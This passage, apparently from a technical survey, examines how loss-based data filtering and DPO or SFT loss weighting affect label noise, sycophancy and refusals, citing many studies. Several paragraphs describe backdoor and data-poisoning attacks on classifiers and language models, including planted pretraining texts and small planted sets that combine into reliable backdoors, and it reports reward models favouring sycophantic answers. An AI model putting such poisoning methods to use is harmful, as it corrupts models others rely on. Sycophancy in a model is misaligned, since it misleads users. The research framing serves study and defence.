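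A filter that dropped the misclassified examples instead of repeating them would have deleted 67 to 97 percent of the worst group. Those examples were useful because of the group they came from. When Liu and colleagues replaced each repeated Waterbirds example with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

Choosing the training settings by average accuracy lowered the method's worst-group accuracy from 86.7 to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 81.1 to 40.6 percent on CelebA. Learning from Failure, an older method used for comparison, deliberately trains its first classifier to do badly on hard groups by using the (1 − p^a)/a loss described above.

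Repeating high-loss examples instead of dropping them would repeat wrong labels along with corrections, so it suits data whose labels are mostly right.

Groups can also fall behind when a classifier labels part of its own training data. In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) compared three classifiers: one trained on a small labelled set, one that also used its own guesses on unlabelled data, and one trained with every true label. They measured each group's accuracy gain from the guesses as a share of its possible gain from true labels. The toxic-comment test used 400 labelled comments and eight groups, defined by the race mentioned and whether the comment was toxic. Five groups got 22 to 29 percent of the possible gain, and the other three lost accuracy. After they balanced the groups and doubled the number of labelled comments, all eight gained.

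A small-loss filter can also let bad data through. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small mark to some training images and gives them all the same label, so that the trained classifier assigns any marked image to that class. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) planted such images in a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, using nine different attacks. In every case, the loss fell faster on planted images than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. A filter that kept the lowest-loss images would have kept the planted ones and made them a larger share of the data. Their defence instead flags the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss as suspect and later trains the network to unlearn them.

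Planted data can be hard to fit or easy to spot. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted texts in a language model's pretraining data without trying to disguise them, and a ready-made quality classifier marked every one as low quality.

### Cleaning human preference data

Developers now use loss-based filters on the preference pairs used to train reward models. Human raters often disagree, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6 percent of labels are wrong in the public dataset HelpSteer and 47.8 percent in another, SHP. Such estimates are rough. The same paper gives 39 percent for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons, while other researchers have estimated 20 to 30 percent. Raters also disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so, unlike the corrupted image labels, these labels are not wrong at random.

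The most direct way to find suspect pairs uses the reward gap, the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. If the gap is d, the usual training loss for the pair is log(1 + e^(−d)), or about 0.13 for a gap of 2 and 2.13 for a gap of −2. Removing the pairs with the lowest gaps therefore removes those with the highest loss, which is small-loss filtering. Selective DPO applies a similar filter when training the language model itself.

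Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. For the reward-gap method, they trained eight reward models on the dataset being cleaned, averaged their reward gaps for each pair, and treated the 10 to 40 percent of pairs with the lowest averages as mislabelled. For the voting method, they used six public reward models, trained elsewhere, and treated a pair as mislabelled if more than half scored the rejected answer higher. They removed the suspect pairs or flipped their labels, then trained Llama 3 8B on the result with DPO. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers. Scores are comparable only within a row.

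| Dataset | No cleaning | Gap, remove | Gap, flip | Vote, remove | Vote, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Filtering with the dataset's own reward models changed little, even though Yeh and Li chose the best of several cutoffs. Removing examples by a vote of outside reward models helped on all four datasets. The scorer is itself a reward model and may share some biases with the models that voted, but GPT-4o also rated the answers after this cleaning as better or equal in 65 to 77 percent of comparisons.

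Flipping did worse than removal in most cases. When Yeh and Li read a sample of the pairs that the vote had marked as unreliable, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, and some were correctly labelled. In the example of 1,000 items, recast as preference pairs, flipping the hardest 100 would repair 50 wrong labels but turn all 50 corrections into examples of flattery, which could amplify a habit that removal can only entrench.

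Even so, flipping can help on average. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that flipping the quarter of HH-RLHF labels that a reward model disagreed with raised the win rate of a DPO-trained model over its starting point from 51.0 to 55.7 percent. The share of flips that are right depends heavily on how they are chosen. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human raters agreed with only 57 to 61 percent of the flips chosen by a single reward model, but with 92 percent of those that a second, "gold" reward model also supported.

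In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) compared self-filtering with co-teaching more directly. They flipped 40 percent of the HH-RLHF labels at random, trained small reward models and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a separate set of preference pairs. Plain training reached 64.4 percent, and presenting the pairs from easy to hard raised this to 71.5. When the model also filtered each batch by its own loss, accuracy fell to 67.6, but when two models filtered for each other it rose to 74.4. Self-filtering also lowered accuracy by 2.5 points when the researchers had flipped no labels. Among the 40 percent of pairs with the highest loss under plain training, 22 percent still had their original labels, so a filter would have discarded those along with the flipped ones.

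### Did cleaning change safety or sycophancy?

Most of these experiments measured general quality. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, but Yeh and Li's main results for it are overall scores and win rates, not rates of attack success or sycophancy. They also note that they could not count how many good pairs each method discarded, because the true labels were unknown.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing safety, and their result favours filtering. They trained one reward model on the full HH-RLHF data and another on a subset half that size, containing pairs with low, stable losses, then used each to train a language model. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the language model trained with filtering to reference answers 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the one trained without it. In one of the low-loss pairs they print, the preferred reply tells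 the user not to litter and the rejected reply is indifferent.

That result makes sense if the filter uses a reward model's loss instead of the assistant's own. An assistant may give a refusal low probability while a reward model scores it well above the alternative, so the filter keeps the correction. The outcome depends on whether the reward model shares the habit the developer wants to change.

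Public reward models often favour sycophantic answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions where each gave the right answer the highest score. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored it above the right one in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Three of the five belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose developers curated its training data heavily, and their rates were 24, 31 and 43 percent. Without an uncurated version for comparison, these figures do not show how curation affected the bias. They do show that a filter based on one of these models could mistake an answer that corrects the user for a labelling error. Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting a single direction from the models' internal activations, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement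 with right ones or causing some other problem.

### Using information from outside the model

The obvious remedy is to judge an example by something other than the loss of the model in training. Mindermann and colleagues proposed one version, RHO-LOSS, in 2022. They first train a reference model on a separate held-out dataset, then give each training example the score

loss under the current model − loss under the reference model,

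and train on the examples with the highest scores. Such an example is one that the current model has not learned but that other data suggest is learnable.

| Example | Probability, current model | Probability, reference model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Wrong label | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Correction | 2% | 60% | 3.4 |

The wrong label and the correction have the same loss under the current model, about 3.9, so only the reference model can separate them, and only if it lacks the habit of flattery. A reference model fine-tuned from the same flattering base on data with few corrections might also give the correction a probability of 2 percent, and the correction's score would then be zero. The method also requires a second labelled dataset, a second training run and an extra scoring pass.

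Checking the suspect labels again is simpler. In the example of 1,000 items, a person could repair the wrong labels and keep every correction by reading only the 100 hardest items. Language models are cheaper judges but often disagree with people. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that an AI judge's labels matched the human ones on 68 percent of about 156,000 pairs from a public chatbot-comparison site. The human labels may be wrong in some of the mismatches, especially if users voted for answers that flattered them. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels to help train a detector of wrong labels. Its precision was over 99 percent on the question dataset where small-loss selection had reached 60 to 81 percent. GPT-4o then relabelled the examples the detector had flagged, and the final classifier also trained on those. However, preferences often lack the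 clear right answers that question types have.

Using several judges helps if their errors are independent. If five judges are each right about a pair 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. If a shared bias toward agreement makes each judge right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 32 percent of the time. Judges from different model families may share fewer errors. When Zhang and colleagues paired a Llama model with a Qwen model of similar size, accuracy was 78.8 percent, slightly higher than with two Llamas (77.6 percent) or two Qwens (77.2 percent). Training two models took about 2.6 times as much computation as training one.

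A filter can also target unwanted behaviour directly. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) chooses which examples to remove by how their gradients relate to safety, regardless of their loss. Training on the filtered data cut the success of an automated attack by up to 22 percent, more than filtering with an AI judge did. A correction that makes the model safer should pass such a filter even if it has a high loss, but the developer has to compute gradients for the data and decide in advance which unsafe behaviour to look for.

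Scoring examples one at a time can also miss effects that depend on how examples combine. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that planted examples too few to create a backdoor by themselves could create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The combination mattered because the clean examples made it clear which feature of the planted ones was important.

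## Preference pairs the model ranks wrongly

Selecting examples with an outside reward model can keep a correction even when the assistant gives it a low probability. DPO computes its rewards from the assistant's own probabilities, so selecting or reweighting pairs by their DPO loss makes the choice depend partly on the assistant's existing tendencies. Two such methods, FocalPO and Selective DPO, raise scores on chat benchmarks by giving less weight, or none, to the pairs that are hardest for DPO. Ordinary DPO gives more weight to the pairs the model ranks wrongly, but it still leaves most of them in the wrong order.

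### How DPO weights a pair

Call the better answer w and the worse answer l. DPO computes a margin for the pair,

d = β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))],

where π is an answer's probability under the model in training and π₀ is its probability under the frozen reference model. The margin measures how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer, relative to the worse one. The constant β, often 0.1 or 0.01, controls how closely the model stays to the reference. A larger β holds it closer, so this β works in the opposite direction to the selection strength in the covariance rule above.

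The loss is the same one that reward models use, −log p, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Its gradient raises the better answer relative to the worse one with weight

β(1 − p).

A pair with p at 10 percent therefore gets nine times the weight of a pair with p at 90 percent.

In DPO, p measures how far training has moved the model towards agreeing with a pair, regardless of which reply the model preferred at the start. Before the first step, the model and the reference are identical, so p is 50 percent for every pair. Suppose the starting model finds a flattering reply to the professor 148 times as probable as a frank one. DPO gives that pair the same initial weight as a pair the model already ranks correctly. If p later falls below 50 percent, training has so far strengthened the model's preference for the flattering reply.

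The starting preference still decides how hard it is to reverse the order of the two answers. If the reference model favours the worse answer by c in log-probability, the definition of d gives

log π(w) − log π(l) = d/β − c,

so the model prefers the better answer only once d exceeds βc. The table shows what that takes at β = 0.1.

| Head start of the worse answer (c) | Margin needed | Loss when the order flips | 1 − p when the order flips |
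|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 (148 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Long answers can easily produce large head starts because the log-probabilities of their tokens add up. If two 200-token answers differ by 0.1 per token, c is 20. With a head start of 50, the pair's own gradient has almost vanished by the time the model prefers the better answer. A smaller β leaves more weight at that point, but the model still has to make up the same difference in log-probability.

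### Rankings that seldom flip

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived this condition in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* and measured how often training meets it. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run, the model had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly when the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop training. The training loss still fell steadily, mostly because the margins grew on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

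Finished models did little better. On most of the common preference datasets Chen and colleagues tried, models such as Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO ranked fewer than 60 percent of pairs correctly. On one dataset, four such models scored 53 to 54 percent when the researchers divided each log-probability by the answer's length, and 40 to 42 percent when they did not. Scores were lower without this adjustment partly because labellers tend to prefer longer answers, and every extra token makes an answer less probable.

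Some wrong rankings would survive even perfect training. If a share α of raters prefers the better answer, the ideal result of DPO or RLHF is

π*(w)/π*(l) = [π₀(w)/π₀(l)] × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

With β = 0.1 and the reference model that favours flattery by 148 to 1, if 60 percent of raters prefer the frank reply, the last factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The trained model would still favour flattery by 2.6 to 1. If 70 percent prefer the frank reply, the factor is about 4,800, and the model would favour that reply by 32 to 1. The order changes at 62 percent. A correct majority label can therefore fail to reverse a model's strong preference for the wrong reply, even when no rule discounts the pair.

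But rater disagreement explains only part of the failure. By this formula, perfect training would have brought the four models to between 67 and 100 percent, depending on β. At the median, the ideal was 19 to 59 points above what they achieved. Most of the shortfall must come from training that stops far from its optimum, so DPO does not necessarily correct the pairs a model ranks wrongly, even though it emphasises them.

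A model's behaviour can change a lot even when its ranking of a pair doesn't flip. If the frank and flattering replies were the only two possible, the model in the 60 percent case would go from flattering the professor 99 percent of the time to 72 percent, with the same ranking accuracy. Rankings of prewritten pairs are also weak evidence about the answers a model writes itself. After training on Blank and colleagues' reversed labels, OLMo 3 almost never abandoned correct answers, so DPO can correct sycophancy thoroughly when enough pairs favour the same behaviour.

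Training longer to correct the pairs the model still ranks wrongly may make its answers worse. Chen and colleagues also measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's own answers to a baseline's. Early in training, this win rate rose with ranking accuracy. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

### FocalPO: slightly less weight on errors

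If DPO rarely fixes misranked pairs, a developer might do better to concentrate on the others. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, followed this reasoning and multiplied the DPO loss by p^g, where g is a small positive number. The idea reverses focal loss, a method from computer vision that multiplies the loss by (1 − p)^g to favour hard examples. Differentiating −p^g log p with respect to the margin gives the new weight, leaving out the constant β:

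p^g (1 − p)(1 + g ln p).

The table compares this weight, with g = 0.05 as in the paper, with the weights in DPO and in a reversed version that Liu and colleagues tested. The reversed version multiplies the loss by 1 − p.

| p | DPO | FocalPO | Reversed weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

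FocalPO's formula gives the most weight to pairs with p just below 10 percent, a margin of about −2.2, where the weight is 50 percent higher than at a margin of zero. The paper describes the weights somewhat differently, as a bell-shaped curve that is highest for margins close to zero and lower for clearly wrong pairs. Under the formula, misranked pairs still get more weight than correctly ranked ones, though less than under DPO. In the Mistral experiments, where β was 0.01, a pair would reach the formula's peak only if training had moved its log-odds 224 units in the wrong direction. Few pairs are likely to go that far, so over the usual range FocalPO gives more weight to a pair the more wrong it is.

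A larger g would change this. The weight becomes negative when p falls below e^(−1/g), which is about two in a billion at g = 0.05 but 37 percent at g = 1. At g = 1, training would therefore push the model further towards the worse answer whenever p was below 37 percent, which could strengthen the behaviour those pairs were meant to correct.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and on Arena-Hard, which uses 500 harder prompts. On both, a language model judges the answers. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. All figures are win rates in percent.

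| Model | Benchmark | DPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.2 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 20.6 | 22.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 16.4 | 17.1 |

The reversed weighting did worse than DPO. Liu and colleagues take this as support for concentrating on correctly ranked pairs, but the two variants differ in strength as well as direction. FocalPO barely changes DPO's weights near p = 50 percent, whereas the reversed version cuts the weight of a pair at p = 90 percent to a fifth. A strong shift towards errors hurt chat quality, and a mild shift away from them helped. FocalPO still gives errors some weight, so the comparison does not establish that ignoring them would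 help.

### Selective DPO: removing the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, went further and deleted the hard pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the preference data randomly in half, trains a model with DPO on each half, and computes each model's loss on the half it was not trained on. After three such splits, every pair has three losses. The method averages them, keeps the pairs with the lowest averages, and trains a fresh copy of the model on those pairs, from lowest loss to highest.

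Gao and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of answers from several language models with ratings by GPT-4, and kept half of the pairs. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 12.5 to 28.9 percent for Mistral 7B and from 15.5 to 25.3 percent for Llama 3 8B. Controlling for answer length reduces these gains from 16.4 and 9.8 points to 12.0 and 6.7, and they acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer answers.

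Several further tests examined why the hard pairs hurt:

- Reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent did not prevent the drop in quality, so wrong labels were probably not the main cause.
- Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into the easy-to-hard sequence helped.
- Training on the easy pairs in shuffled order worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain came from excluding hard pairs and hardly at all from the ordering.
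- With Qwen 2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64 percent at 3 billion parameters to 71 percent at 7 billion and 81 percent at 14 billion.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed what a small model can learn. If the trend continues, a developer of a much larger model would have reason to discard very few pairs. But their printed examples show that pairs are hard for several reasons. The moderately hard pairs involve long sums or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Gao and colleagues themselves say that two of the three hardest pairs are mislabelled, with wordy preferred answers and short, correct rejected ones. Flipping the labels in such a mixture repairs some pairs and spoils others, so the label-flipping test cannot show that most of the discarded labels were right.

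Whether the filter keeps a corrective pair depends on whether training on the other half of the data moves the model towards the correction. The model's initial preference for flattery does not by itself raise the pair's loss, because DPO's loss measures movement away from the reference model. Suppose 1,000 pairs set a frank reply against a flattering one, and 700 of them label the frank reply better. The scoring models would probably learn frankness from these and assign a high loss to the 300 pairs that favour flattery, so the filter would remove them. If only 300 pairs favoured frankness, the same filter would remove the corrections.

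Selective DPO is thus most likely to entrench a habit when corrections are rare or outnumbered. This can go unnoticed, as in OLMo 3's preference data, whose labels indirectly favoured sycophancy. Gao and colleagues did not test Selective DPO's filter on such data.

### Chat scores and truthfulness

The FocalPO and Selective DPO papers report no tests of sycophancy or refusals, but both report scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later repeated Selective DPO on two models and ran TruthfulQA again. All scores are percentages.

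| Method | Model | Before preference training | DPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FocalPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 51.7 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| FocalPO | Mistral 7B | 43.0 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| Selective DPO | Mistral 7B | 43.1 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Selective DPO | Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.7 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Selective DPO | Llama 3 8B | 45.3 | 53.5 | 51.3 |
| Selective DPO | Gemma 2 9B | 48.0 | 57.0 | 54.7 |
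| Selective DPO, repeated | Llama 3 8B | 45.2 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| Selective DPO, repeated | Mistral 7B | 42.9 | 53.1 | 46.0 |

FocalPO improved on DPO for both models. Selective DPO scored below DPO in three of the four original comparisons, by at most 2.3 points, and in the repeated runs the loss ranged from zero to seven points. All the models ended above their starting score, so the filter reduced the improvement in truthfulness but did not make the models less truthful than before.

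TruthfulQA does not include pressure from a user or give the model a reason to deceive, so these scores do not measure sycophancy, or dishonesty as the MASK benchmark measures it.

Chat win rates are even less informative here. They measure whether a judge likes a model's answers to a broad set of requests, which is useful to a developer who wants to avoid damaging the model. But, as with small-loss filtering, a better average can hide lost corrections. If 8 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts involved a mistaken user, a model that flattered all eight would lose at most one percentage point, far less than Selective DPO gained. The score could rise if the judge prefers agreeable answers. Win rates also don't measure refusals unless the prompts include harmful requests.

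In the Selective DPO paper, one model did worse at mathematics even though the chat score improved. Mistral 7B scored 30.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after DPO but 14.5 percent after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the filter, which removed many mathematical pairs because they are often hard, and partly to the automatic marker, which rejected correct answers that the model gave in a conversational form. When they kept 60 percent of the data instead of 50, the score recovered to 28.6 percent. The filter could also remove pairs that correct a habit such as sycophancy, if those pairs were concentrated among the hardest.

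### Results in favour of the hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about which pairs to keep in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They computed the DPO margin of every pair with a model that had already completed preference training, then trained other models on only the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest margins, including any negative ones. Reward models trained on these pairs had the highest accuracy on RewardBench's safety comparisons for all four datasets.

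| Dataset | Hardest 10% | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% chosen by Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 80.6 | 79.1 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Skywork | 84.5 | 80.1 | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| RLHFlow | 82.2 | 80.8 | 79.1 | 79.4 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that hard pairs carry information about safety. But it concerns reward models, whose accuracy does not show how an assistant behaves, and the gains over the full data are only between one and four points. The reward model trained on Skywork's hardest tenth also did worse on the reasoning comparisons, scoring 61 percent, against 84 percent with all the data.

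Qi and colleagues also trained an assistant with DPO on the hard pairs. It had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than their version of Selective DPO on every dataset, but only by a few points, and training on a random tenth of the data often did nearly as well as training on all of it. Their version may also differ from the original, because they describe it as selecting pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues rank pairs by held-out DPO loss.

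Differences between the starting models could explain some of the conflict. Qi and colleagues' assistant began from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, while Gao and colleagues used models fine-tuned on a single set of chats. The Qwen results suggest that more capable models can learn from harder pairs, so a better-prepared model might benefit from data that harm a weaker one. Neither group tested this directly.

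Pang and colleagues found that the training objective matters as well. They defined a pair as hard if an AI judge rated its two answers almost equally. Such a pair is ambiguous, but that does not mean the model disagrees with its label. Models trained with DPO learned poorly from these pairs. Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the clearer pairs, then supervised fine-tuning to the better answers from the 7,387 most ambiguous ones. For Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 9.4 percent with DPO and 14.4 percent with MixDPO, and using the ambiguous pairs for fine-tuning worked better than discarding them.

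The method was sensitive to its settings. When Pang and colleagues moved half of the data, instead of about a tenth, to the supervised stage, the score dropped to 3.8 percent. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored below DPO for Llama 3 (16.6 against 20.4 percent) and slightly above it for Mistral. Still, the result gives developers an alternative to deleting corrections that DPO handles badly. They can use the frank answer as a demonstration in supervised training, where the ordinary loss gives the most weight to improbable tokens.

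The paper's runs of Selective DPO also cast doubt on how reliable the method's gains are. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 16.8 to 30.4 percent, but the length-controlled score fell slightly, from 9.4 to 8.9 percent. For the Instruct version of the same model, the length-controlled score fell from 19.5 to 3.3 percent. The paper does not explain this larger drop, and poorly chosen settings might have caused it.

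### Near-identical pairs can weaken refusals

A safety test provides good evidence that some difficult pairs should be removed. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the worse one declines faster. Other answers then gain probability, and the loss does not control which ones.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model to prefer "No" over "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. In OLMo 1B, the probability of "No" fell from 85 percent to as little as 1 percent, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

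They then used DPO to train two assistants to refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request they sampled two answers from the assistant itself and labelled a refusal better than a harmful answer. If both answers were refusals or both were harmful, a reward model chose between them. The assistants already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70 percent of the pairs. The training made both assistants comply with unsafe requests more often. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma 2B, with similar drops on requests the models had not seen.

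The explanation lies in how the model represents the answers internally. Let h(w) and h(l) be the sums of the model's final internal vectors over the tokens of the two answers. Razin and colleagues define a similarity score,

h(w)·h(l) − |h(w)|²,

and show that a higher value predicts a larger fall in the better answer's probability. When two refusals have similar representations, pushing one down pulls the other down with it, and harmful answers can gain what the refusals lose.

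Razin and colleagues filtered the data with a length-adjusted version of the score. Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores stopped refusals from falling and raised the refusal rate above its starting level. This worked better than adding a supervised loss on the better answers. Keeping up to 15 percent gave similar results, but keeping more made refusals fall again.

This filter removes pairs whose answers are alike, whichever answer the model ranks higher. Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tend to score high, while pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tend to score low and stay in the data. A filter on DPO loss would often do the opposite. If the scoring models rate two refusals about equally, p is about 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If they rank a corrective pair wrongly, with p at 20 percent, the loss is 1.61, so the filter would remove the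 corrective pair first.

Near-identical pairs should be especially common when a habit is strong and the developer samples both answers from the model. If 2 percent of an assistant's replies to mistaken users are frank, only about 4 percent of sampled pairs contain one frank and one flattering reply. In nearly all the rest, both replies are flattering and the preference depends on some other quality, such as style. No one has tested whether DPO on such pairs makes frankness even rarer, but in Razin and colleagues' experiment, training only on pairs in which both answers were harmful also reduced refusals. Adding frank replies from another source would give DPO a contrast between frankness and flattery to learn from. Razin and colleagues found no loss of refusals when they trained on varied answers that people had labelled.

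A developer guided by chat scores would not have chosen this filter. When Pang and colleagues used the similarity score to filter UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B's length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 9.4 percent with plain DPO to 8.1 percent with 90 percent of the pairs kept, and to 6.2 percent with half kept.

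## Fine-tuning on demonstrations: unlikely tokens and unknown facts

If sampled pairs rarely contrast a frank reply with a flattering one, a developer can instead train the model directly on frank replies. Ordinary SFT suits this job because it gives improbable tokens the most weight. For the same reason, it can make models forget other skills and copy accidents of wording. Since 2025 researchers have therefore proposed replacements, most of which reduce this weight. The effect on a correction depends on why a token is improbable. The token may be noise, one of many acceptable wordings, a fact the model never learned, or the start of a behaviour the model can produce but rarely does.

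### Four ways to weight a token

*On the Generalization of SFT* introduces Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). The paper first rewrites SFT as reinforcement learning, in which the model samples a token, gets a reward of 1 if the token matches the demonstration, and receives an update divided by the token's probability. When a match is rare, the division makes the update very large, and the paper attributes unstable training and poor generalisation to this. DFT cancels the division by multiplying each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token. This takes one line of code and produces the a = 1 weights derived earlier.

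In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ignore every token whose current probability is below a threshold. To justify this, they used Gemini 3 Pro to sort the tokens of several answers to the same question into essential reasoning and interchangeable wording. Qwen3-4B gave most of the essential tokens a high probability, and most of the low-probability tokens were interchangeable wording.

Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), the method of Diao and colleagues, weights the loss on each token by how widely the model spreads its probability, regardless of which token is the target. EAFT measures this spread as entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when the model is certain of one token. It computes the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens, divides by the maximum of about 3.0, and multiplies the loss by the result. When the model is certain, it therefore learns almost nothing from the target token,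 even if the demonstration contradicts its prediction.

Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, do the reverse. Their method, RankTuner, treats an improbable target as a serious error if the model was confident and as harmless if the model was undecided. Let R be the target's position when the model's tokens are ranked by probability, and E the average position of a token drawn from the model's own distribution. The multiplier is then

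2^(f(E) − f(R)), where f(x) = 1/log₂(x + 1).

The table shows what each method multiplies the ordinary loss by in three situations, assuming that ProFit's threshold is above 5 percent.

| Situation | DFT | ProFit | EAFT | RankTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 98% sure of another token, target at 2% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.28 |
| 20 tokens at 5% each, target ranked tenth | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Model 98% sure of the target | 0.98 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

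Examples that correct a firm habit fall in the first row, where three of the four methods nearly or entirely erase the correction. Unlike DFT and ProFit, EAFT distinguishes a model that the example contradicts from one that is undecided, but it uses this distinction to preserve the model's existing answer, while RankTuner uses it to change that answer. Yu and colleagues tested RankTuner on mathematics and code, so its effect on bad habits is unknown.

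### Where a frank reply is surprising

The opening of a frank reply is the part a flattering model is least likely to produce. Once the reply has begun "Actually, that sum is wrong", even that model can predict much of the rest. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for refusals. If the model is almost certain to continue a refusal once one has started, the gradient from the later tokens is at most their number times √(2ε)/(1 − ε), where ε is small when the model is this certain. Most of the correction therefore happens in the first few tokens.

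Suppose a frank reply has 40 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 2 percent and each of the others 80 percent. If we use the earlier gradient weights as a rough measure of influence, the first token supplies 11 percent of the total under ordinary SFT and 0.3 percent under DFT. If training ignores tokens with a probability below 20 percent, the first token supplies nothing. Training then teaches the model to continue a correction that has already begun, which is of little use if the model never begins one itself.

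This loss may not matter in mathematical data, where the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT training were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". In a reply to a mistaken user, the lowest-probability tokens would probably include words that signal disagreement, such as "actually" or "no".

### Mathematics, medicine and unfamiliar puzzles

Li and colleagues compared the ordinary loss with the a = 1 loss across 8 models, 27 benchmarks and 7 subject areas. They found that the better choice depends on how well the model's prior fits the task, which they measured as the average probability the model gives to the training tokens before fine-tuning. In mathematics, this average was 81 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 76 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. It was about 50 percent in medicine and about 1 percent on puzzles built from "figfonts", large letters drawn with keyboard characters.

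The scores below are average accuracies in percent for mathematics and medicine, and exact matches for the puzzles.

| Task | Model | Before | Ordinary loss | a = 1 | Ordinary loss, cutoff at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 | 38.2 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 | – |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 | – |
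| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 | – |
| Puzzles | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | – |

In mathematics, most of the damage from the ordinary loss came from the least probable tenth of the tokens. Li and colleagues found that a smaller model did better when trained on only the most probable tenth than when trained on all the tokens.

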